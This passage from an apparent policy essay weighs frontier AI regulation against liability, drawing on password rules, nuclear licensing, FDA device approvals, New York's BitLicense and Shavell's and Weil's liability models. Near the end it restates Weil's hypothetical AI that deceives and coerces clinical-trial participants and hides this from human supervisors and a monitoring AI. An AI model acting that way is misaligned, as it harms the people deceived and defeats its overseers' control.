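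In early 2020, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security reversed its advice to change passwords regularly. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring et al., 2023) surveyed German companies before and after the reversal. Among companies that described their password policy, 39 of 52 said in 2019 that passwords expired, compared with 28 of 72 in 2023. When the researchers asked directly in 2023, 45 percent of all 80 companies surveyed still had expiry. The true share among German companies is probably higher, because the researchers recruited participants through the federal office's newsletter, whose readers are more likely than most to know its current advice.

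Many of these companies still believed that regular password changes made them safer. But several said that a customer, a chief executive or an official rule required the changes. One company was trying to abolish password expiry but reported that "the auditor still has to be convinced."

Nobody had to enforce Burr's password advice for it to become entrenched. It was specific and easy to check, so it appealed to anyone who needed a checklist. NIST was free to correct it, but doing so did not change the contracts and audit forms that had copied the original. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) now forbid organisations that follow them to require periodic password changes or mixtures of character types. According to NIST, this revision took almost four years, two drafts and nearly 6,000 comments, even though it changed only guidance, not law.

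If a few large customers or insurers start asking every frontier developer for the same test score, the test can stay in use after it stops being useful, even if no agency requires it. This weakens the case for leaving safety practice to companies as a way to avoid entrenchment. It also makes it more plausible that the Frontier Model Division's non-binding guidance would have become requirements.

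### Nuclear rules written around one kind of reactor

Most American nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The US Navy chose this type for its submarines, electricity companies followed, and regulators wrote detailed rules around it. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission issued general design criteria for water-cooled plants. A few years later it required that emergency cooling keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius), because hotter tubes react with steam and can fail.

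The temperature of the tubes that hold the fuel is a good proxy for safety in a light-water reactor. But in some molten-salt reactors the fuel is part of the liquid salt, so there are no tubes to keep cool. A rule limiting tube temperature is irrelevant to whether such a reactor is safe.

US nuclear rules never banned designs other than light-water reactors. US regulators licensed a helium-cooled reactor at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, which produced commercial power from 1979 to 1989. The developer of an unusual reactor can ask for exemptions and propose its own safety criteria, but it must pay for the regulator's time, at about $300 an hour in 2023. An extra 20,000 hours of review for an unfamiliar design would add $6 million. The developer also would not know in advance what evidence would satisfy the officials. A company that built another light-water reactor could avoid much of this cost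 and uncertainty.

Revision was slow. Power stations had typically needed emergency plans for a zone of about ten miles around them. In 2015 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing, proposed adjusting emergency planning to suit smaller and newer reactors, and the final rule came out in 2023. In 2019 Congress ordered the commission to write a licensing framework for all types of reactor by the end of 2027, 56 years after the design criteria. The law's stated purpose included developing "the expertise and regulatory processes necessary to allow innovation", a passage that the Institute for Law & AI quotes as a model of stating a rule's purpose.

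In December 2023 the commission approved construction of a test reactor cooled by molten salt, the first American reactor not cooled by water to get this approval in more than 50 years. The gap had causes besides licensing. American companies ordered very few reactors of any kind after the 1970s, and persistent technical problems at Fort St. Vrain put buyers off. Nobody knows how many other designs would have succeeded under more flexible rules.

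Nuclear regulators had good reason to enforce rules early, since people were building light-water reactors and the rules suited them. The problem was that the rules prescribed details that assumed this one design, and working around them was slow and expensive. AI legislators could repeat this mistake by assuming that every dangerous model comes from one enormous training run, or that a developer always controls the computers its model runs on.

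### What it costs to keep rules open to change

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that most work on AI governance focuses on what the rules should be and neglects the legal infrastructure that produces them. The history of exposure limits supports her argument, because OSHA has known for decades that many of its rules are out of date. Legislators can provide for revising rules in several ways, all of which have drawbacks.

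An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether a rule is still worth having, but it also lets opponents end a good rule by blocking its renewal. A federal law had required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists since 2007, but Congress had to keep renewing it. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew it again, but a single senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the programme lapsed. Expiry dates also make it hard for companies to plan, since a company may build a testing team for a duty that ends in three years.

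Legislators can reduce this risk by letting the specific measure expire while keeping the general duty behind it. If the 95 percent test lapsed, Alder would still have to take reasonable precautions against misuse. Revoking its advisory provisions similarly let OSHA apply the general duty to the hazards they had covered. But without the number, Alder would be less certain of what it had to do, and someone would have to judge whether its precautions were adequate.

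Scheduled review is gentler, because the rule stays in force unless someone changes it. Companies lose little certainty, and they know when a change might come. Lobbyists also know, and a large developer, unlike a small charity, can afford to send experts to every review. The Institute for Law & AI says American agencies often treat existing reviews as a formality, but it still recommends reviews and notes that they often work well in other countries. Officials can also ask the wrong question during a review. Those who revised the supercomputer controls kept asking how high the limit should be, when they needed to ask whether the speed of one machine still mattered. And a review would not have fixed the exposure limits, because OSHA already knew what was wrong with them but could not assemble enough proof to satisfy a court.

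Legislators can also keep technical details out of the statute and let an agency set them in rules or guidance. Agencies can sometimes act very quickly. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the chipmaker Nvidia modified its products to stay just inside the limits. A year later the department restricted the modified chips too, and according to the Institute the new rules took effect less than a week after they were announced. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if companies redesigned a chip to get around the rules again, she would control it "the very next day."

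Changing rules quickly deters evasion, but it makes it hard for companies to plan. It also usually means less public consultation, which favours companies whose staff already talk to the officials. Even guidance can become a requirement, as it did with passwords. An agency can make this less likely by leaving out numbers it can't defend, as Microsoft did, or by telling auditors plainly that companies may depart from the guidance.

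A right to use an equivalent measure would help Alder most directly. Alder could switch to its looser filter with account monitoring once it had shown the regulator that this stops more attackers than the required filter. The EU AI Act already gives developers a version of this choice. The regulator needs some skill to grant it, but it only has to decide whether the new method is at least as good as the old one, which is easier than deciding how much safety is enough. If the same testers attack both systems and 20 in 100 succeed against one but only 5 in 100 against the other, officials can learn a lot from the difference, even if neither figure predicts what real terrorists would do.

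Even with this freedom, Alder must run the trials and wait for an answer before it knows whether it can switch. A start-up that can't afford the trials may just install the standard filter. Case-by-case decisions also give companies a chance to lobby in private, especially when the evidence is too dangerous to publish. The regulator could at least publish which methods it has accepted and let every developer use them. This would help start-ups, although Alder would have less reason to pay for research that its rivals could use for free.

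OSHA's history also suggests letting an agency improve a rule on the same kind of evidence it needed to adopt the rule. Under such a law, OSHA could have replaced the 1968 limits whenever the hygienists published a better list. But an administration that disliked regulation could have weakened the limits just as quickly, and chemical companies would have had a strong reason to influence what the hygienists wrote.

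## What early enforcement costs innovation

Regulation can impose four kinds of burden on a company trying to make something new. One is waiting for permission, as the hypothetical company Alder does before it can use a better filter. Immature safety practices cause some of these burdens much more than others.

**Compliance expense** is what Alder pays for lawyers, reports and auditors. Complying with any regulation costs money, however mature the field. Much of the expense is fixed, because a framework takes about as long to write for a small company as for a large one.

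Requiring companies to get permission causes **delay**. Builders wait for permits even though safe construction is well understood, and an AI regulator without agreed safety tests will probably take longer to decide.

Companies are unsure what will satisfy the regulator mostly because safety practices are immature. A hotel owner can look up how many sprinklers to install, while Alder can only guess whether a filter that stops 97 percent of dangerous requests is good enough. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

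Discretion lets officials favour a friendly company or punish a critic. If the law forbids "unreasonable risk" and nobody has an accepted way to measure it, a biased decision is hard to tell from an honest one. Vague mandates are more likely when safety practices are immature, but legislators can still limit what officials may do, as Anthropic proposed with its list of four violations. Having no statute doesn't prevent the problem either, since the federal government restricted Anthropic's models without one.

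### Why the first medical device of its kind waits longest

The best evidence on uncertainty comes from medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk devices, such as heart valves, before companies can sell them. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern examined whether the first company with a new kind of device waited longer for approval than the companies that followed. Her data covered 847 approvals between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). The FDA gives each type of device a product code, so she could compare the first device under each of 249 codes with later ones.

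The first devices spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in review than later ones. MedWrench's *Two Eminent Reasons to Speed Device Approvals* (2015) reported that Stern estimated the cost of this delay at about $6.7 million per device, roughly 7 percent of the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Earlier research had found the opposite pattern for drugs, whose approval rules Congress had tightened in 1962.

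Stern found that the extra review time had little to do with how new the technology was. The FDA first approved an implantable defibrillator, which shocks the heart back into a normal rhythm, in 1983. From 1998 it gave some modified versions new product codes. These versions still faced a delay even though the agency had years of experience with defibrillators, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. The delay arose because companies did not know what evidence to submit and officials had not settled how to assess it.

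Clearer FDA criteria sped up the approval of medical devices. Across nine types of device, approval times fell by an average of 6.1 months, or 41 percent, after the agency published guidance. The fall was 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug, and 2.8 months for heart valves. Companies began applying to sell the stents in 2002, but the FDA published its criteria only in 2008, after five companies had applied and four had won approval.

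Some of this improvement may have come from practice, since reviewers had often handled several similar devices by the time they wrote the guidance. The defibrillators suggest that practice alone was not enough. The study also covered only approved devices. Stern (2013) said she was not judging how much safety to trade for speed, and a longer review may sometimes have been worthwhile.

An AI agency that had to approve every frontier model would be in a worse position than the FDA was with stents in 2002, because the FDA could at least require a clinical trial and count heart attacks. Frontier models also become outdated quickly. If Alder 5 would stay competitive for a year, a 7.2-month delay would use up 60 percent of that time.

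The agency could still copy part of the FDA's remedy. Even before it knows how much safety is enough, it could tell companies which tests to report, how to report them, and how long a review would take. Alder would then know what to submit, though not whether it would pass. If the agency also published a pass mark before it had good evidence for one, it would risk entrenching a bad test.

More funding may not speed up a regulator's reviews. The Mercatus Center's *Effects of the Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act* found that the law, which funded device reviews through company fees, was associated with slightly longer approval times.

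Regulatory uncertainty can also slow companies that are not yet waiting for approval, since a company may sensibly put off building a factory until it knows what the factory must produce. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* (Kwon, Youtie and colleagues, 2022) studied medicines and devices built from extremely small particles. It found that uncertainty about the FDA's approach slowed the move from research to practical applications, particularly on emerging topics.

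Lighter review can greatly increase innovation once a technology is familiar. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved established devices, such as soft contact lenses, from its strictest class to the middle one. Patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140 to 315 percent relative to similar devices, with no detectable rise in serious injuries. But Rogers warned that easing the rules early, while people are still discovering how a device can fail, may increase the danger. The FDA therefore regulates very novel devices strictly at first and relaxes the rules later, whereas waiting for mature practices would mean starting with no enforcement.

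### New York's licence for virtual-currency firms

New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses the state's AI office, has regulated a young industry before. In June 2015 it introduced the BitLicense for companies that held virtual currency for customers or exchanged it for ordinary money.

New York's bitcoin licence had a $5,000 application fee, but the exchange Coinsetter said it spent nearly $50,000 on applying, and another exchange, Bitstamp, put its cost closer to $100,000 (Roberts (2015), in *Behind the “exodus” of bitcoin startups from New York*). At least ten companies, including Kraken, Bitfinex and Poloniex, left the state or stopped serving its residents. Kraken said the licence cost more than the New York market was worth. Most of the best-funded companies stayed, including Coinbase and Circle, and 22 companies had applied by August 2015.

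*Inside New York's BitLicense Bottleneck* (Wieczner, 2018) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services had issued five licences by May 2018. Japan, also a strict regulator, had issued 16 within about nine months of starting. The payments company BitPay had to resubmit its paperwork because a financial quarter ended while it was waiting. Arnold Spencer, the general counsel of a company that ran Bitcoin cash machines, did not think any single request was unreasonable, "but it can't be a three-year process."

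Immature practice explains only part of this, since checking owners' backgrounds and keeping customers' money separate are old banking precautions. The department also seems to have been short of staff, and Fortune (2016) reported that licensing stalled after its head, Benjamin Lawsky, left.

Supporters say the strictness was worth it. Adrienne Harris, who later ran the department, said in 2025 that the failed companies FTX, Voyager and Celsius "didn't pass our test and therefore couldn't do business in New York" (Hamilton (2025), in *New York Finance Watchdog Harris Says State's BitLicense Is Still a Global*). But the department had not refused FTX's American arm a licence. Its application was still pending when the group collapsed, according to The Block's *NY regulator warns against Congress overriding state crypto regimes*. The delay may still have protected New Yorkers, who could not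 legally use that exchange, but it is not evidence that officials had spotted the fraud.

Celsius still reached New Yorkers. The state's Attorney General said its collapse affected more than 26,000 of them, Blockworks' *Celsius Founder Mashinsky Defrauded Thousands for Billions in Crypto* reported.

Some licensed businesses also let customers down. The Attorney General accused sister companies of Genesis Global Trading, the fifth BitLicense holder, of defrauding 29,000 New Yorkers through a lending programme called Gemini Earn. The companies agreed to a $2 billion settlement, according to Newsday's *State AG Letitia James announces $2B settlement with cryptocurrency firms*. Gemini, a licensed exchange, had offered the programme to its customers, but a lawyer told Fortune (2023) that the programme fell outside the department's oversight.

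The state comptroller audited the BitLicense programme and found "limited assurance" that the department was supervising licence holders adequately. Two of the eight applicants in the sample had not completed fingerprinting (Blockworks' *New York comptroller says the financial regulator ‘needs to do more’*). The licence clearly imposed costs and probably prevented some losses, but it is hard to say whether the costs exceeded the prevented losses without comparing New Yorkers' losses with those of people in similar states.

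New York's AI office can't delay a frontier developer in this way, because registration doesn't depend on the quality of the developer's safeguards. National Law Review advises developers to expect detailed document requests and comprehensive reviews like those the department gives financial companies. These would mainly add expense. If legislators later required approval before release, the department could have another queue of applicants.

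### Start-ups, investors and open models

A start-up may have enough money for 18 months. If two of its 20 employees spend that time on compliance, it loses a tenth of its staff's work before it has sold anything. Investors also have to guess which rules will apply by the time the company is large enough to compete with Alder, and those who can't tell may fund something else. Most AI start-ups build products on a frontier model rather than training their own, so a regulator that blocks Alder 5 could ruin companies it doesn't know about.

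Several states could add their own requirements. The investment firm a16z argues that bills like those in California and New York create expensive procedures that do little for safety and impose costs far outside the state. Day (2025), in *Viewpoint*, warned of 50 different compliance regimes that would burden start-ups most.

Developers of open models can't monitor or recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a duty to prevent misuse after release could amount to a ban on open release, even if the law never mentions open models. Such a ban would hurt users as well as developers. Hospitals can run open models on their own computers without sending patients' records elsewhere, and outside researchers can study and modify the models. Restricting open models could slow the research that is supposed to make safety practices mature.

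California and New York apply their main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which answers much of the complaint about expense. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model at the states' threshold of 10^26 operations at about $100 million, and counted fewer than ten developers above even the lower level of 1.5 × 10^25. Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that five to ten American companies were building frontier systems.

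Some organisations that are usually wary of regulation accept this approach. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praised SB 53's clear and limited scope. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

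The thresholds help a start-up less if it depends on someone else's frontier model, and they do little for a large developer that publishes its weights. The state laws help these companies in another way, because they don't require companies to get their safeguards approved or to meet a minimum level of protection. An open developer can comply by describing honestly what it can and can't control. But exempting small companies has a drawback, because small organisations can also build influential and potentially risky models, as CCIA, a technology trade association, points out.

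#### What compliance might cost

Most of the figures that opponents quote concern other laws. According to a January 2026 article in Fortune, compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of AI systems and costs small businesses in California nearly $16,000 a year. The article was about rules on hiring tools, and the $16,000 came from privacy and cybersecurity requirements.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17 percent to development costs. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 17 percent would be $17 million, about 40 times the €400,000 figure. The two figures would match for a project costing about €2.4 million, far less than a frontier model. According to AEI, California officially estimates that its privacy risk assessments would cost businesses across the economy between $89 million and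 $354 million in the first year. None of these estimates covers SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law.

Suppose complying with a frontier law takes 20 people who cost $400,000 each, or $8 million a year. That is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 1.6 percent for one that has just passed $500 million. Neither company is likely to abandon its next model over this, though the smaller one might be tempted to arrange its business to stay below the $500 million threshold.

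### Whether large developers want rules that burden their rivals

When Amodei called in June 2026 for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules "to lock in its own dominance". The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can spread the fixed cost of complying over more sales and soon learns what officials want.

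Medical devices provide some evidence for this. Rogers found that small companies with little regulatory experience increased their innovation most when the FDA relaxed its rules. An earlier version of Stern's study, *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2014), found that companies short of money were 25 to 52 percent less common among makers of first devices than among makers of later ones.

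Current frontier laws put their main duties on large companies, which is the usual reply to the claim that they crush small start-ups, and a good one. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, which would be strange if they had expected it to protect them. But a law can still favour one large company over another. A law requiring a test costs a company almost nothing if it already runs that test, while a rival that doesn't would have to pay to add it. A duty to monitor accounts would similarly favour companies that sell access to their models over those that publish the weights.

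Thresholds can also be lowered. Anthropic has already proposed lowering the computing threshold, though its rules would still exempt small companies. Legislators can ask which companies already comply with each proposed rule and which would have to change. The answer may show why a company supports the rule, but not whether the rule works. A hotel chain that already has sprinklers benefits when the law requires its competitors to install them, but the requirement still makes the competitors' guests safer.

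### When regulation helps companies find customers

A hospital considering Alder 5 can't easily test the model's safeguards itself. If it trusts a regulator's checks, it may buy a product it would otherwise have avoided. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* studied this effect by comparing medical devices in the United States and Europe. Stricter American testing delayed products and raised costs, but the evidence suggested that it also gave buyers valuable information. In the paper's model, American policy was close to optimal, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

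Some virtual-currency companies hoped for a similar benefit. Roberts reported that Coinsetter's chief executive disliked regulation but thought a BitLicense might help customers feel safer. However, the customers who lost money through Gemini Earn had dealt with a licensed exchange.

Little comparable evidence exists yet for frontier AI, and the effect depends on the quality of the test. A surgeon can learn from a clinical trial how often a stent fails, but a hospital learns much less from a certificate saying that Alder's filter stopped 97 percent of a standard set of requests. Immature practice can therefore make regulation more expensive and official approval less useful to buyers. The device economists also estimated that monitoring products after they go on sale could bring further gains. An AI agency could start doing that by collecting and publishing incident reports, without first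 deciding how safe a model has to be.

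## Liability after harm as an alternative

A legislature that makes developers pay for the damage their models cause does not need officials who can judge which safety measures work. Suppose a company called Alder could make a catastrophe less likely by using a stricter filter, monitoring accounts or delaying a release. If Alder expects to pay for the damage, it has reason to find out which of these prevents the most harm per dollar, and to switch as soon as its engineers learn something new. If the catastrophe happens, the state only has to add up the damage. Anthropic's 2024 proposal to replace most pre-harm enforcement with liability relied on this idea, which economists had already studied for decades.

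### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1983 paper that the Journal of Legal Studies published the following year, the Harvard economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation. He found that the choice depends on four things:

1. Who knows more about the risk. The owner of a tree knows better than any agency whether it might fall on a neighbour's garage. An agency may know more about whether a chemical causes cancer.
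2. Whether the company or person who causes the harm can pay for it.
3. Whether they may escape a lawsuit, for instance because nobody can trace the harm to them.
4. What the system costs to run. Courts have work to do only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to check companies that may never have one.

The first condition mostly favours liability for frontier AI, since developers know their own models best, although governments know more about weapons. The fourth also favours liability, but only slightly, because even a well-paid team of specialists would cost little compared with the damage in question. The second and third create the difficulties for liability, and Shavell thought they helped to explain why governments regulate nuclear power and asbestos instead of leaving them mainly to the courts.

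### A safeguard that the developer has no reason to buy

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expressed the problem of payment as a formula. Let x be what a developer spends on safeguards, p(x) the chance of a catastrophe, which falls as x rises, and H the damage the catastrophe would do. Society is best off with the x that minimises

x + p(x) × H.

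But a court can't collect more than the developer has. If its assets are A, the developer will choose the x that minimises

x + p(x) × min(H, A),

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two. As long as A is at least as large as H, the two formulas are the same and the developer takes the right amount of care without any official telling it what to do. If A is smaller, the developer ignores all the damage beyond A. (Shavell also multiplied the second term by the chance that the victims sue, which is 100 percent here for simplicity.)

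Suppose a $100 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $400 billion catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It prevents $2 billion of damage on average, so society should want it. But a developer with only $5 billion to lose saves an average of $25 million (0.5 percent of $5 billion), so it will skip the safeguard. The developer would need $20 billion at stake to break even.

This objection to relying on liability looked strong in 2024, but the largest developers have since become much richer. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion by the end of that day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If a court could collect all of that, Anthropic would bear the full $400 billion. The safeguard would then save the company $2 billion on average, so it would buy it.

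After a catastrophe, a court could not collect anything close to an AI company's previous market value, which for Anthropic was $965 billion in May. Market value is what investors will pay for a company's future profits, and a catastrophe would destroy many of those profits because customers would leave and governments might take the model off the market. Market value can also change quickly without a disaster.

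Cash is a better guide to what Anthropic could pay victims. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the documents the company filed before selling shares, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that it had $131 billion on hand. The sale has since brought in more. But Mowshowitz also put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, while Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, wrote of a "$441 billion asterisk". Either figure is more than three times the $131 billion. If the company went bankrupt, suppliers with broken contracts would compete with the victims for whatever was left.

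The table shows how much the same reduction in risk is worth to developers with different amounts to lose, and whether they would pay for it at each of two prices.

| What a court could collect | Value of the safeguard to the developer | Buys it for $100 million? | Buys it for $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $25 million | No | No |
| $131 billion | $655 million | Yes | No |
| $400 billion or more | $2 billion | Yes | Yes |

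Liability can therefore make a rich developer buy cheap safeguards but not expensive ones that would still be worth their cost to society. The gap between a safeguard's value to society and its value to the developer grows with the size of the catastrophe. If the damage were $10 trillion, halving the risk would be worth $50 billion to society but only $655 million to a developer with $131 billion to lose. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's own filing warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", the worst of which would leave no one to sue.

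The deterrent effect of liability also depends on how likely the developer thinks a catastrophe is. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic presented it as an advantage that honest sceptics could choose not to guard against catastrophes they considered unlikely, "though they do so at their own peril". A developer that thinks the safeguard would cut the risk from 0.01 percent to 0.005 percent expects to save $20 million, even if it could pay the whole $400 billion. It will skip the safeguard, and if it is wrong about the risk, other people will bear most of the consequences.

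### Proving who caused the catastrophe

Suppose a terrorist group makes a virus with help from the AI model Alder 5, two rival models and a university textbook. Experts conclude there is a 40 percent chance the attack would have failed without Alder 5. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it is more than 50 percent likely to have caused the harm, according to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the field. Alder 5's developer would pay nothing, and so might both of its rivals. Liability therefore gives a company that foresees this no financial reason to prevent such an attack, even if it could afford the damages.

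Courts have sometimes made companies pay in proportion to the chance that they caused the harm. Suppose Alder's model creates a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe and other sources create a 3 percent chance. If a catastrophe happens, the chance that Alder caused it is one in four, so Alder pays a quarter of the damage, H. Before the event, it expects to pay 4 percent × ¼ × H, or 1 percent of H, which matches the risk it created. This restores the right incentive, but the court has to know both percentages. Courts that don't know them have sometimes used market shares, which would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size.

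Splitting damages between companies causes a different problem. Suppose the law splits the $400 billion equally between Alder and a company that built a laboratory assistant on Alder 5, and either could install a $1.5 billion safeguard. The safeguard would reduce expected harm by $2 billion but each company's expected payment by only $1 billion, so neither installs it. Shavell showed that a negligence rule can avoid this. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less than reasonable care, and if only one was careless, it pays all the damages. Each company then has the full $400 billion at stake, provided it can pay and the court knows what reasonable care was.

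Some harms are even harder to attribute. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants liability to be the main way of governing AI, gives an example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) in which Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI, hurrying to stay ahead, releases something dangerous. Meta may have contributed, but Weil concedes that no court could plausibly make it pay. A developer abroad may also ignore an American judgment unless courts in its own country will enforce it.

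Litigation takes years, which weakens the threat further. A company that could earn 10 percent a year needs to set aside only about half of a payment due in seven years, unless the court adds interest. The managers who skipped the safeguard may have left by then. Victims may also go uncompensated if the company has spent its money or collapsed.

### What a court would have to know

Courts decide most accident cases under the negligence rule. To apply it perfectly, a court would have to know the damage, what the company did and what it should have done. What the company should have done depends on p(x), or how much each safeguard reduces the risk. If a terrorist got past Alder's filter, the court would have to decide whether stopping 97 percent of dangerous requests was good enough, the same question the regulator could not answer before the release.

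Under Anthropic's proposal, courts would have compared a developer's safety framework with "best practices or relevant standards", although the company thought these were too unsettled for regulators to enforce. A judge would have no clearer standards to apply than a regulator would, unless the field had matured by the time of the trial.

A court has some advantages over the regulator. It knows that a particular safeguard failed and can find out how, both sides will pay for expert witnesses, and it only has to decide one case instead of writing a rule for the whole industry. But judges do not usually have a staff of model testers, and a jury that has just heard how an attack succeeded may doubt that a careful company could have missed the danger. The court also learns little from the failure about safeguards that nobody attacked.

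More importantly, the court learns all this after the developer has made its decision, so liability prevents harm only through how the developer expects a court to rule, perhaps years later. Shavell analyzed how companies respond when courts set the wrong standard of care. If a company can't predict the error, it tends to take too much care, to leave a margin for the court's mistakes. When the standard is predictably too low, companies do only what it requires, and when it is far too high, they may ignore it and risk the lawsuit.

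Court decisions can also entrench bad practice. If a jury found Alder negligent for switching to a looser filter with account monitoring, lawyers across the industry would advise their clients to keep strict filters, even where looser filters with monitoring worked better. Even though no official had written a rule, developers would treat the verdict as one, as companies did with the password advice that auditors copied.

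#### Paying regardless of fault

Legislators could spare courts from deciding what an ideal developer would have done by adopting strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The court would still have to establish the damage and who caused it. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American law already applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite.

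Strict liability has two further advantages over negligence. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it has too little reason to consider whether to release another risky model. Weil also expects courts to define reasonable care by established practice, so he argues that negligence gives companies no reason to discover better safeguards. Strict liability gives them a reason, since any reduction in harm saves them money.

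But strict liability depends more on the defendant being rich, and legislators have to weigh that against the greater demands negligence places on courts. Under strict liability, the $100 million safeguard would reduce the expected liability of a developer with $15 billion by 0.5 percent of that sum, or $75 million, so the developer skips it. Under negligence, if the court would treat the safeguard as reasonable care, the same developer would escape liability by installing it. Without it, the developer faces a 1 percent chance of losing $15 billion, an expected loss of $150 million, so it installs the safeguard. The safeguard is worth buying only if the developer has at least $10 billion at stake under negligence, or $20 billion under strict liability.

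Critics also worry that liability would discourage innovation. Alder can't charge for every benefit of its model, such as the lives that a drug discovered with its help might save, but it would have to pay for every harm. It might then withhold a model that does more good than damage. Weil responds that governments should subsidise the benefits directly through grants and prizes. That is sensible in principle, but to set a subsidy large enough to matter, officials would have to estimate how much good each model does.

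### Insurance

The state can require developers to insure against catastrophes they couldn't pay for themselves. Weil wants the required coverage to rise as models become capable of more dangerous things. A developer would have to pay for the risk as soon as it released a model, and an insurer might judge that risk more cautiously than a company that believes in its own product.

In the $400 billion example, if the 1 percent chance is now annual, an insurer that charged exactly the expected damage would charge $4 billion a year without the safeguard and $2 billion with it. Even a developer with $5 billion would spend $100 million to save $2 billion. But this works only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard halves the risk. If it charges everyone the same, a fully insured developer gains nothing from the safeguard, and compulsory insurance has made matters worse. Shavell therefore noted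 that a state may do better to forbid liability insurance when insurers can't observe how careful their customers are.

Insurers need the same knowledge as regulators and judges. They have a stronger reason to acquire it, because they lose money when they are wrong. They can also hire people at market salaries and refuse customers whose answers don't satisfy them. But they normally learn from many past claims, and no AI company has yet caused a $400 billion catastrophe.

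Anthropic told investors that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). If no insurer would sell a policy to a developer like Alder, it could release its model only by persuading investors to put up the money. An insurance requirement would then work much like a regulator's power to block a release, except that private parties would hold that power. Weil admits that the requirement is "a bit of a hybrid" of liability and regulation. Officials would still have to test each model to decide how much coverage it needed.

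The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear plant operators in the United States to buy insurance and limited their liability, which left the public to bear the largest losses. Weil rejects this approach for AI. He argues that nuclear liability mainly has to compensate victims because regulators already know how to make a plant safe. He says nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, and that capping liability would remove developers' reason to find out.

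A tax on risk would avoid the need for an insurer. A developer with $5 billion couldn't pay $400 billion after a catastrophe, but it could pay a yearly tax of $4 billion for a 1 percent risk, and halving the risk would save it $2 billion a year. However, officials would need an estimate of the risk to set the tax before any harm occurred, and they don't have one.

### Damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore wants courts to make developers pay for those risks earlier, when a model does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more. Developers would pay punitive damages on top of compensation.

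His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants and causes each of them $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing such a deceptive system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the participants, so each receives another $20 million.

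Under this scheme, a developer pays for a catastrophic risk while it still has the money. A jury that has seen how a system failed knows more about its dangers than a regulator did before release. Weil replies to sceptics that every policy on AI risk, including regulation, depends at least implicitly on some estimate of how large that risk is.

The size of the award depends heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe. If the jury put that chance at 0.02 percent, the punitive damages would be $200 million, and at 2 percent they would be $20 billion. Two honest experts could easily differ by that much. American courts would also resist the award under current doctrine. They generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards many times the ordinary damages, and Weil's $2 billion is 200 times that amount. He wants legislatures to change the rules in advance, since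 developers can't respond to a liability that courts might take years to establish.

This approach also depends on near misses happening. Suppose only one in ten releases that carry this risk leads to a lawsuit like the one over the clinical trial. Before release, the developer's expected cost from a $2 billion award is then $200 million, a tenth of the risk it creates. Shavell's general remedy is to divide the damages by the chance of having to pay them, which would raise the award to $20 billion. If near misses were even rarer, the award would soon exceed what the company could pay, which is the problem Weil meant to solve.

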